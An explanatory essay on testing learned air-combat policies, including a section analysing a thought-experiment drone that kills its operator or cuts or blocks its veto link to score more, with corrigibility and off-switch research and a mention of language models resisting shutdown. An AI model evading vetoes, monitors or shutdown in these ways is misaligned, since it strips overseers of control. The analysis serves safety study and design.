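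The new limits were stricter. Shield AI's criteria for breaking off an engagement included descending below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. In DARPA's video about the flights, quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, a speaker says there were "no violations of the training rules". By contrast, both the agent and the human pilot routinely broke such rules in the simulated contest.

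However, the statement covers the whole system. The agents had trained with the rules, the safety trips limited what the agents could do, and the people on board could intervene. A clean record does not show how often an agent would have broken a rule without the other protections. Finding that out would require the programme to publish how often the safety trips activated.

### A real opponent whose position came by radio

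ACE also made tracking the opponent easier than it would be in war. The X-62A had no sensors that could follow an opponent in every direction at close range, so the team fitted both aircraft with pods that exchanged their positions and movements by data link, and the agent received its opponent's position from the opponent's pod.

Hefron pointed out that these data contained noise, unlike the perfect information in the AlphaDogfight simulator, and called them a step towards real sensing. Valpiani said in The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies Up* that starting with good data on the opponent lets testers isolate the other differences between simulation and flight. If an agent with its own sensors had flown badly, the team could not easily have told whether it had lost track of the opponent or misjudged how its own jet would respond.

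That is sound engineering, but it limits what can be learned from the dogfights. The agents' skill at close range depends heavily on information that only a cooperative opponent provides, since an enemy will not transmit its position.

### How randomised simulators prepare a policy for a real aircraft

No simulator matches an aircraft exactly, and engineers do not know all the errors in advance. Domain randomisation deals with this by training in many slightly different simulators. Where ordinary training maximises the expected score J(π) in one simulator, randomised training maximises the average

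E_ξ [ J_ξ(π) ]

Here ξ (xi) is a set of simulator settings, such as the aircraft's mass or the delay before its controls respond, and the software draws a new set for each episode. The policy normally does not receive ξ as an input, so it has to act in a way that works across the whole range of settings or respond to how the aircraft is moving.

In an invented example, an aircraft dives vertically at 800 feet per second and must level out before it reaches a floor of 10,000 feet. In the simulator it can turn with an acceleration of 160 feet per second squared (about 5 g), so it needs roughly 800² / 160 = 4,000 feet of height. Staying low as long as possible has some tactical value, so the agent learns to delay leveling out. The real aircraft turns with 10% less acceleration and needs about 4,440 feet.

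| Variation of turning ability in training | Height at which the agent must start to level out | Lowest point in the real aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,000 feet | 9,560 feet, below the floor |
| Up to 10% | 14,440 feet | 10,000 feet |
| Up to 30% | 15,710 feet | 11,270 feet |

The agent breaks the limit without randomisation, and with 30% randomisation it gives up nearly 1,300 feet it could have used. The table's figures also assume that the agent learns to stay above the floor in every simulated aircraft, which depends on the penalty for going below it. If the penalty is small and the variation is spread evenly up to 10% either way, the best average score might come from starting at 14,200 feet, even though about a quarter of the simulated aircraft would then go below the floor. Randomisation exposes a policy to more conditions, but the reward function still determines how much safety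 margin it leaves.

Experiments with small racing drones follow the same pattern. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), researchers trained networks with different amounts of randomisation and flew the promising ones on real quadcopters. The drone missed the gates when its network was trained without randomisation. Training with 10% gave the highest real score, and training with 30% made the drone fly more slowly. The gap between simulated and real scores grew as randomisation fell, so it was larger at 10% than at 30%, even though the drone flew better at 10%. A small gap therefore does not show that a policy flies well, since a very cautious one may score modestly in both simulation and reality. Each real test had only three 12-second flights.

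*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an idea of typical ranges. In simulation, thrust, drag and inertia varied by up to 10% either way and mass by up to 5%, and commands took effect up to 40 milliseconds late. The starting position, speed and attitude also varied, so that the policy could not memorise a fixed sequence of controls. The policy then flew real drones without further training.

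Randomisation can still miss a difference that has nothing to do with physics. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy whose inputs at first included the time since the engagement began. That number stayed small in the simulator. In real flight tests, the controller ran continuously while a person switched its authority on and off, so the clock ran far past anything in training and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. Varying the flight model by up to 30% helped with errors in that model, but not with the clock problem, which came from how people ran the test. The researchers removed the input, which had not helped the policy anyway.

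### Have Remy: missile evasion with the pilots' hands off

The Have Remy project used domain randomisation on the X-62A. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School ran the project during 2025 with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, which made it public in February 2026. The name refers to the rat that controls a cook's movements in the film Ratatouille.

Its main aim was to find out whether agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations could apply what they had learned in a real jet. Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents. According to the magazine Aerospace America, the best ones advanced through low- and medium-fidelity simulations to high-fidelity ones, in which the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. At least five agents reached the final phase, which consisted of about six flights in autumn 2025.

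This design combines two approaches to the transfer gap. Dantas and colleagues emphasize fidelity, because an accurate model of the jet and its equipment lets an agent keep more of what it learned. Have Remy used simple simulators for high-volume training and realistic ones to select agents. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), a company account, refers to billions of simulated missions and training that took hours. Promoting agents through different simulators should also weed out those that had exploited a quirk of the first one, unless the later simulators shared it.

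For each trial, the crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and started it. The agent then flew the jet until it dodged a simulated missile, was hit by it or went beyond the safety limits. The agent responded to a warning that the test system supplied, although Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes the AI as detecting the missile. People set the safety limits and chose the scenarios, while the agents learned the evasive manoeuvres. The agents could only evade, so they were not engagement policies by the definition used here.

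Most of the manoeuvres, such as weaving or rolling upside down and pulling, looked familiar to Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project. The exception was a left turn. A pilot normally banks left and pulls back on the stick, which presses the crew into their seats. An agent instead banked right and pushed the stick forward, so the jet swung left in a wide outside turn with negative g, and the crew floated up against their straps. Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on board for one of the flights, called that flight extremely nauseating.

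Pilots avoid negative-g turns because people tolerate negative g badly, so their avoidance doesn't prove that the manoeuvre is poor. This human limit wouldn't apply to an uncrewed aircraft. With people on board, a designer would need to include their comfort and tolerance in the score or set a limit on negative g. The project would have to compare the agent's survival rate with and without such turns to find out whether the turn was a good idea or a fault.

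The participants chose to judge the project by whether the agents behaved in the air as they had in simulation, not by how many missiles they dodged, because some scenarios made escape impossible. Wu, Wang and a Lockheed Martin manager all concluded that the method worked. The company reports more than 100 test points and "robust sim-to-real transfer". It also used monitoring software to measure how closely each agent reproduced its simulated performance, but its account includes no figures for this.

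Even if the flights matched the simulation very well, they showed only that the real jet responded to the controls as the simulated one did. The missile was a software model in both the simulation and the flights, so the flights could not have revealed a mistake in that model. If real missiles turn more tightly than the simulated ones, an agent could fly exactly as it had in training, pass every test and still be hit in war. The same applies to the simulated guns in ACE.

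### Centaur: a learned policy that recommends the shot

Centaur, an agent Helsing trained by self-play, came closest to making an engagement decision. It made three flights on Saab's Gripen E over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025. It controlled the aircraft in fights beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire.

Most public information about the flights comes from the two companies. Helsing (2025) writes that the agent can gain decades of virtual experience in 24 hours, and Antoine Bordes, the company's vice-president for AI, put the total at about 50 years by the third flight. These figures measure only the amount of practice, which does not correct errors in the simulator. Helsing also writes that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" in flying complex missions, but its announcement does not give a count of wins and losses.

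On the third flight, a crewed Gripen D played the opponent. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the engagements began at different distances, speeds and angles. Both sides had support from an airborne radar aircraft, and in some runs the team switched off the command data to see how the agent performed without it. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* says the first two flights were conducted "via a simulator", but Helsing and Saab count all three as live. Perhaps only the opponent was simulated on the first two.

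Centaur used the Gripen's own sensors, which made the test harder in that respect than the ACE dogfights. The software ran in the jet's avionics and exchanged data with its existing flight controls and communications. A safety pilot could take back control at any time, and the missiles were simulated.

The learned policy therefore chose when to recommend a shot, and the human pilot decided whether to take it. Helsing's announcement says more loosely that the agent "ultimately engages adversaries", although it also describes the agent giving fire commands to the pilot. A pilot can check whether the contact is hostile and whether the orders allow an attack. In a fast fight, it is much harder to check whether this is a good moment for a long-range shot, because that judgement comes from a network trained on more fights than any pilot will ever fly. Many pilots would probably follow the cue,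 at least on timing.

Marcus Wandt, an experienced test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, flew with the agent and found its behaviour predictable. He said it was "not a given" that a human pilot would win against an AI-supported opponent, and he expected the odds to shift further. Wandt has direct knowledge of the system, but his company also wants to sell it.

### What a few flights can establish

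A few flights can reveal a large problem. If poor transfer made an agent fail in half of its flights, it would have under a 2% chance of completing six in a row without a failure. The X-62A and Gripen flights therefore show that policies trained in a simulator can be of some use in a real fighter.

They cannot rule out less frequent failures. If an agent fails each trial independently with probability q, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably possible after n trials without a failure.

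| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 3, the number of Centaur flights | 63% |
| 21, the number of ACE flights | 13% |
| 100, roughly the number of Have Remy test points | 3% |

These figures are generous because they assume every trial tested the same policy. ACE changed its software almost daily, so its last agent had flown far fewer than 21 times. The Have Remy tests covered at least five agents, with about 20 test points each if divided evenly. Even 20 perfect trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%. A single flight can include many engagements, which adds evidence, but engagements on the same day with the same aircraft and opponent are not independent.

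Advocates of these programmes can answer that the flights were never meant to prove reliability by themselves. Test teams record how the jet behaves, correct the simulator and then run millions of fights in the improved version. Fortune (2024) describes this cycle on the X-62A and quotes Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, as saying that until you fly "it's all guesswork". Lockheed Martin's engineers also recreated what the agents had done in the air and could test a correction within hours.

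The best argument for the method is that a simulator that has predicted many flights correctly deserves more trust than one nobody has checked, and the millions of fights it runs can expose rare failures that real flights never would. But that trust extends only to the conditions the flights covered. Flights against one cooperative F-16 can correct the simulator's aerodynamics, but not its assumptions about enemy tactics, missiles or civilian traffic.

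It is also harder to extrapolate from past flights when the policy is learned. In Prince's *The AI Test Force*, Valpiani warns that such software, given the same task twice, can produce two completely different outcomes. Partly for that reason, neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned software for flight-critical systems when ACE announced its results in 2024.

### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s in 2026

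Since then, the American programme has started to remove some of the conditions that made its first dogfights easier. In April 2026, in a project called Have Heat, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor pod that tracked a T-38 training jet, and an agent used the data to fly the X-62A into position to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), a company statement, reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. It does not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

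Have Heat did without the data link, which had been the largest artificial advantage in the 2023 dogfights. Centaur had flown on its own aircraft's sensors about ten months earlier. An intercept is simpler than a dogfight, however, and the T-38 was the agreed target from the start, so the agent had to find and follow an aircraft but not work out whose it was. A parallel project, Have Holidays, tested stricter software to keep agents within limits set by the user, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The Air Force plans to add a radar to the X-62A next.

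In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was also flying a standard F-16 with an added autonomy kit, one of the jets converted under the VENOM programme. The kit does not change the aircraft's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described AI-flown mock dogfights within visual range as routine.

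DARPA will use the VENOM jets in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which focuses on combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. The programme will start on crewed F-16s and then move to an uncrewed combat aircraft. The earlier simulations and flights left out integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions, uncertain knowledge of both sides, and deception, all of which DARPA's *AIR* describes as "previously avoided research dimensions".

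One of AIR's two technical goals is to build fast models that represent their own uncertainty and improve with more data. Such a model could estimate missile performance as a spread of values instead of a single figure, and an agent trained on it might learn to keep a greater distance when the spread is wide. These models would help correct the weakness that Have Remy's flights could not expose. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general running the programme, said in July that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it.

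The Air Force wants this software for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters, and hopes to field the first by 2030. The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* reports that the Air Force expects human operators to keep authorising lethal attacks for the foreseeable future, and F-22 pilots to be the first to control the drones from the air.

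## The drone that attacks its operator: a thought experiment examined

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator's orders lowered its score, but no such simulation had taken place. The diving drone and the soldier who walked away from the goal came from real training runs, whereas this story is supported only by its reasoning. Parts of that reasoning are sound, and simple arithmetic shows which ones.

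### A conference talk and its correction

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London on 23–24 May. According to Robinson and Bridgewater's report for the Society, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, he warned that AI is easy to deceive and finds unexpected ways to reach its goals. In his example, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. The operator sometimes told it not to destroy a site, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. After its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

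A screenshot of the report spread on Twitter, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The Guardian ran the story on 1 June, and news outlets around the world followed. On 2 June the Society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". The simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military.

An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton led a test group. But Hamilton himself said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated", which largely answers that doubt.

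### What the drone would gain

Hamilton gave no numbers, so suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each. The drone never misses and may fire unless it receives a veto, and the operator vetoes three of the attacks.

| What the drone does | No penalty | Penalty of 20 for harming the operator | Penalty of 50 for harming the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
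| Attacks the operator, then all ten sites | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Cuts the radio link, then attacks all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A penalty of 20 is too small, because the three forbidden sites are worth 30. A penalty of 50 is enough on this mission, but not on one where the operator forbids six sites. The drone would then earn 40 by obeying and still earn 50 by attacking the operator.

A designer could set the penalty at a million, which would deter the drone from attacking its operator but not from attacking the radio link. If the designer then penalises damage to the tower, the drone can still earn 100 by flying behind a hill that blocks the signal, or by firing before the operator has time to answer. In *Corrigibility*, a paper on designing AI systems that accept correction, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) object to such penalties in general. A penalty leaves the incentive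 to avoid correction in place, they argue, so the machine has a reason to look for methods the penalty does not cover. They compare adding a penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil.

The table also depends on whether the drone treats the operator's silence as permission to strike. In Hamilton's story, the human gave the final approval. If the drone needs that approval for each site, killing the operator earns it nothing, because no more approvals will come. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a similar arrangement in which a control centre keeps sending messages and the machine treats their absence as a command to stop, so cutting the radio link would earn it nothing either.

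This is probably the simplest protection, but an enemy who jams the radio also stops the drone. The drone could also still be rewarded for misleading the operator. If it could send pictures that made the three forbidden sites look like permitted ones, it would still earn 100.

### Scoring by what the operator would have decided

Another fix is to change the reward for striking forbidden sites. Before a simulated episode starts, the designer can list the sites the operator would forbid, then apply that list even if the operator is dead or out of contact.

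| Scoring rule | Obeys the vetoes | Removes the operator, attacks all ten | Removes the operator, attacks only the seven permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site earns 10 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Forbidden sites earn 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Forbidden sites cost 10 each | 70 | 40 | 70 |

If attacking a forbidden site scores zero, removing the operator gains the drone nothing and uses fuel, so obeying scores slightly higher. If attacking a forbidden site instead loses 10 points and the drone cannot tell which sites are forbidden, asking the operator raises its score. Because 70% of the sites are permitted, attacking without asking earns an average of 7 − 3 = 4 points per site, while asking first earns 7.

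Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove a general version of this. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. The action has a value U to the human, which the robot does not know for certain. The robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[ π(U) U ] − max{ E[U], 0 }

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action. In the drone example, Δ is 7 − 4 = 3. If the human always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The robot gains information about its goal from the veto, so it has a reason to stay in contact with the operator.

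The result weakens when the operator makes mistakes. Suppose the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the site is permitted or forbidden. Waiting then earns 7(1 − e) − 3e, or 7 − 10e, on average. This is more than 4 if e is below 0.3, so an operator who is wrong less than 30% of the time is still worth consulting.

When the drone is more confident, the operator can make far fewer mistakes before waiting lowers its score. If the drone is 99% sure that a site is permitted, attacking at once earns 9.8 and waiting earns 9.9 − 10e, so it does better without the operator if the operator errs more than 1% of the time. That confidence may be misplaced, and a drone needs a veto most when it is wrongly sure of its target. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the related result that, when the human is fallible, a robot will leave its off switch alone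 only if it is uncertain.

Sometimes the machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. They also show that a designer cannot simply make a machine as uncertain as possible, because such a machine is of little use.

Even with a perfectly rational human, a machine may have reason to act without asking if each has information the other lacks. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person knows which version of an operating system is running, while an AI assistant knows which version a piece of code will work on. The best joint plan can have the assistant sometimes run the code without checking with the person. An operator and a drone are in a similar position if only the operator knows about a ceasefire and only the drone's camera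 shows a launcher preparing to fire.

A designer could prevent such overrides by always scoring the operator's decision as correct. The drone would then gain nothing by overruling the operator, but it would learn to copy the operator's mistakes, including misidentifications like the one aboard the Vincennes. The designer also has to predict what operators will decide. Real operators may forbid an attack because friendly troops have just moved in or negotiations have begun, and a score can cover those reasons only if somebody has put them into the simulator.

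### Paying the drone for obeying a veto

The designer can instead keep the value of the sites unchanged and give the drone points for each veto it obeys. At 10 points per veto, obedience scores 70 + 30 = 100, the same as removing the operator.

The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a thought experiment in which a person has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. The AI has a reason to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person. That reason would disappear if the AI valued being blown up as highly as succeeding.

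The reward for each veto has to be exactly right. At 8 points per veto, obedience earns 94, and the drone would still earn more by removing the operator. At 12, obedience earns 106, but a drone that received ten vetoes would earn 120, so it could gain by provoking them, for instance by aiming at a hospital until the operator objected. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, a machine has a reason to prevent the stop command if the reward for obeying it is too low, and a reason to cause the command, possibly by doing deliberate harm, if the reward is too high.

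*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that the second problem is less serious than it looks, because a machine whose goal is to be shut down will press its own off button if it can reach it. By the same logic, a drone given too large a reward for vetoed attacks would veto its own attacks if it could, making it useless as a weapon but not dangerous.

The right payment also changes from shot to shot. If the drone has a 60% chance of hitting a site, the attack is worth 6 points, and a payment of 10 is too much. The formal version therefore calculates an adjustment f for each situation:

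f = E[ score without a veto ] − E[ score after a veto ]

Adding f to the machine's reward after a veto makes the total equal, on average, to the reward expected without a veto. The timing of this calculation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an added reward based on the machine's expected reward once it has reached the point where a human can stop it. This may still leave the machine an incentive to take a route that avoids that point.

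Even with a reward that exactly makes up for a veto, the drone will give up nothing to keep the veto working. Soares and colleagues prove that, until a veto arrives, such a machine acts exactly like one that believes no veto will come. If flying behind a hill saves fuel worth a tenth of a point and also blocks the radio, the drone will fly behind the hill. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* recommends building the machine so that disabling the veto uses up substantial resources, but flying behind a hill can block the radio without using extra resources.

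The formula can also reward a machine for causing its own interruptions. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a machine scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. The machine could build a small arm that presses its off button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would rise to 10, and the formula would also give the machine 10 after tails. Its expected score would double, although the coin would be no more likely to land heads. A drone scored this way could gain by provoking a veto whenever an attack was about to fail.

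Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, describes the general aim as a machine that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise does its job competently. Soares and colleagues also required any new machines the agent builds to obey the button, and they did not find a score that met all their conditions.

For a drone trained in a simulator, scoring by the operator's decisions looks like the better starting point because it teaches the drone not to attack forbidden sites. Compensating the drone with points for being stopped only makes it willing to be stopped. If enemy jamming cut the link and silence still counted as permission, a drone trained that way would attack all ten sites, because the forbidden ones would still be worth 10 points each.

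### What training would need before a drone could learn this

A drone could learn the behaviour in Hamilton's story only if several things were true of its training:

- The simulator contains an operator with a position on the map, not just a rule that issues vetoes.
- The drone's weapons can harm that operator, or the equipment that carries the orders.
- The vetoes stop when the operator dies, and the drone may then fire.
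- Forbidden sites still earn points.
- The drone tries attacking the operator often enough, by chance, for the algorithm to pick up the gain.

Two-team air-combat simulators such as BVR Sim do not meet even the first condition, since they contain only aircraft and missiles. A programmer who wanted to add vetoes would probably write a rule that blocks some shots, which the drone could not attack. A large wargame in which the enemy can destroy command posts would come closer, because its headquarters are already objects that weapons can hit, so here more realism would make the behaviour easier to learn.

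A drone could learn to attack its operator without "realising", as Hamilton put it, that the operator was in its way. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes how such learning could begin by accident, when a robot in one trial happens to block access to its off button. A drone that chose at random among ten sites and the operator would attack the operator first in one episode out of eleven, and would tend to score higher in those episodes. If the operator sat hundreds of miles away, a drone flying at random would almost never get there, but it could lose radio contact behind a hill in any episode.

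The learning algorithm also matters. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the average reward for going out is only 0.5. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

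Q-learning avoids this mistake because its updates use the value of the best next action, even if a human then prevents it. A drone trained this way would learn a value of 10 points for reaching a site (ignoring discounting) even though the operator blocks 30% of the attacks, so removing the operator would not raise that value. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the value of the action that actually follows. A drone trained with it would learn a value of 7 points and could gain 3 points per site by removing the operator.

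Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning can learn the same behaviour it would have learned without interruptions, and that a small change gives Sarsa the same property. Their argument assumes the designer's reward function is correct, but here the score wrongly rewards attacks on forbidden sites. A Q-learning drone would have no reason to attack its operator. But it would also learn nothing from the vetoes, so it would attack a forbidden site as soon as nobody stopped it.

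Interruptions do affect what other common methods learn. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one in which the agent can take a longer path to a button that disables its interruption. It classes policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards higher reward, as unsafe in this respect unless modified. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that methods that only search for the highest total reward can favour policies that avoid being overridden. Such a policy may steer towards places where the supervisor cannot intervene, or choose actions that do not trigger an intervention. The paper also cites an experiment with no operator, in which an agent learned to fool a software filter that was supposed to block its dangerous actions.

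### Would ordinary design and testing prevent it?

Much of the criticism of Hamilton's story is about its engineering. The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when a geofence, a boundary built into the software, could prevent such attacks. It also suggested a separate switch that could shut off the weapons or the engine. A rule against releasing weapons near the operator would work like the X-62A's hand-written safety limits, and no number of points could outweigh it.

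Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, adds that tests are meant to find such behaviour, and that a drone that fired on its operator would fail the review that US policy requires. Wood sees some use in the drone's inventiveness, as long as designers can keep it within the law. Wood thinks the greater danger is that public outrage over failed tests will lead developers to hide them.

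These arguments are convincing against the story as Hamilton told it, because an attack on the operator would be at least as obvious as the diving drone's descent. They are weaker against less obvious ways of escaping a veto. A geofence protects the operator and the tower, but not the line of sight between the tower and the drone. A drone that flies low behind hills, where the tower's signal is blocked, may look as if it is sensibly taking cover from enemy missiles. To notice the problem, testers would have to compare the number of vetoes the operator sent with the number the drone received.

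The tests also have to include vetoes. If the operator approves all ten sites, the drone earns 100 points whether it obeys the operator or removes them, so it gains nothing by misbehaving. Even a hundred such missions without misbehavior would provide almost no evidence of what the drone would do when the operator refused.

In 2007, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications when they crossed the international date line. Wood uses the example to argue for openness about mistakes, but it also shows that a tested system can still have a fault that nobody thought to look for.

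Hamilton responded to the controversy by saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to, because the result was obviously a "plausible outcome". He was right about the incentive. Under the scoring he described, with silence treated as permission, the drone would score higher by removing the operator than by obeying. But that does not show that a particular training run would find this behaviour, or that a competent team would make all the design choices it depends on. In later experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down so that they could finish a task, but they were not weapons trained on a score like this one.

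Designers can check for the incentive before training starts by calculating the drone's best possible score when it receives and obeys every veto, and its best possible score when no veto gets through. If the second score is higher, the scoring system rewards losing contact with the operator, whether or not the drone ever learns to cause this.

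## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: when reality differs from the expected mix of targets

In the spring of 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people aboard. Patriot's computer classified radar contacts by rules that people had written, not by a learned policy, and soldiers launched the missiles. Its mistakes are useful for judging learned policies because, unlike the attack by Hamilton's drone, they happened, and investigators documented them well. The rules and the crews' training suited a battle in which most contacts were enemy missiles, but almost everything flying over Iraq was friendly. A policy trained in a simulator where most contacts are hostile can be unsuited to real conditions in the same way.

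### A Tornado returning to base

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Tornado was at about 18,000 feet, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the official inquiry. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

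Patriot was used in the war to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but it received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

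FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, adds that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. The unit had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

The British inquiry traced the wrong classification to the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many kinds of these missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to the known threat from Iraq.

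The Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted IFF mode might have identified the aircraft, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and knew little about what else was in the air.

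Patriot crews had also learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. This crew's training had concentrated on generic threats, not on the threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official news release. The British inquiry counted those rules among the causes.

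### Two batteries and one Navy jet

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18C back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot missiles destroyed the jet. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had mistaken it for an incoming Iraqi missile. Investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but their public summary gave no details of the violations and did not explain the misidentification. Outsiders therefore know much less about this case than about the Tornado. The one-minute figure applies only to the Tornado.

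There had been warnings in earlier exercises. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in March 2000 and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. A press account in the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who visited a Patriot command post. He said operators there were seeing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft marked as ballistic missiles, and that a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

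### Four thousand friendly flights per enemy missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, and none of them caused damage or deaths. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The committee put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

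The committee identified three main shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the committee was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. Such a protocol would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq.

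In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot similarly mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, though nobody was hurt.

Of the eleven objects that Patriot engaged in the committee's account, nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the same two shootdowns give an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, which makes the system sound much more reliable. The committee estimated that Patriot's 60 or so units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and with that many observations, even an extremely unlikely error will probably happen.

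### From 99% right to 9% with the same recogniser

Suppose a recogniser raises an alarm for 95% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of all others. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common hostile objects are.

| Share of objects that are hostile | Correct alarms per 100,000 objects | False alarms per 100,000 objects | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
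| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 9 in 41,009, as in Iraq | 21 | 1,000 | 2% |

Statisticians call the share of hostile objects the base rate. The recogniser is equally accurate in every row, but as enemies become rarer, it has fewer of them to detect and more harmless objects to mistake for them. An alarm multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by 95 (the 95% detection rate divided by the 1% false-alarm rate), so odds of 1 to 999 become 95 to 999, and the object is still probably harmless.

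Overall accuracy, a common test measure, is the share of all objects that the recogniser labels correctly. It rises from 97% when half the objects are hostile to 99% when one in a thousand is, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would wrongly think the recogniser had improved.

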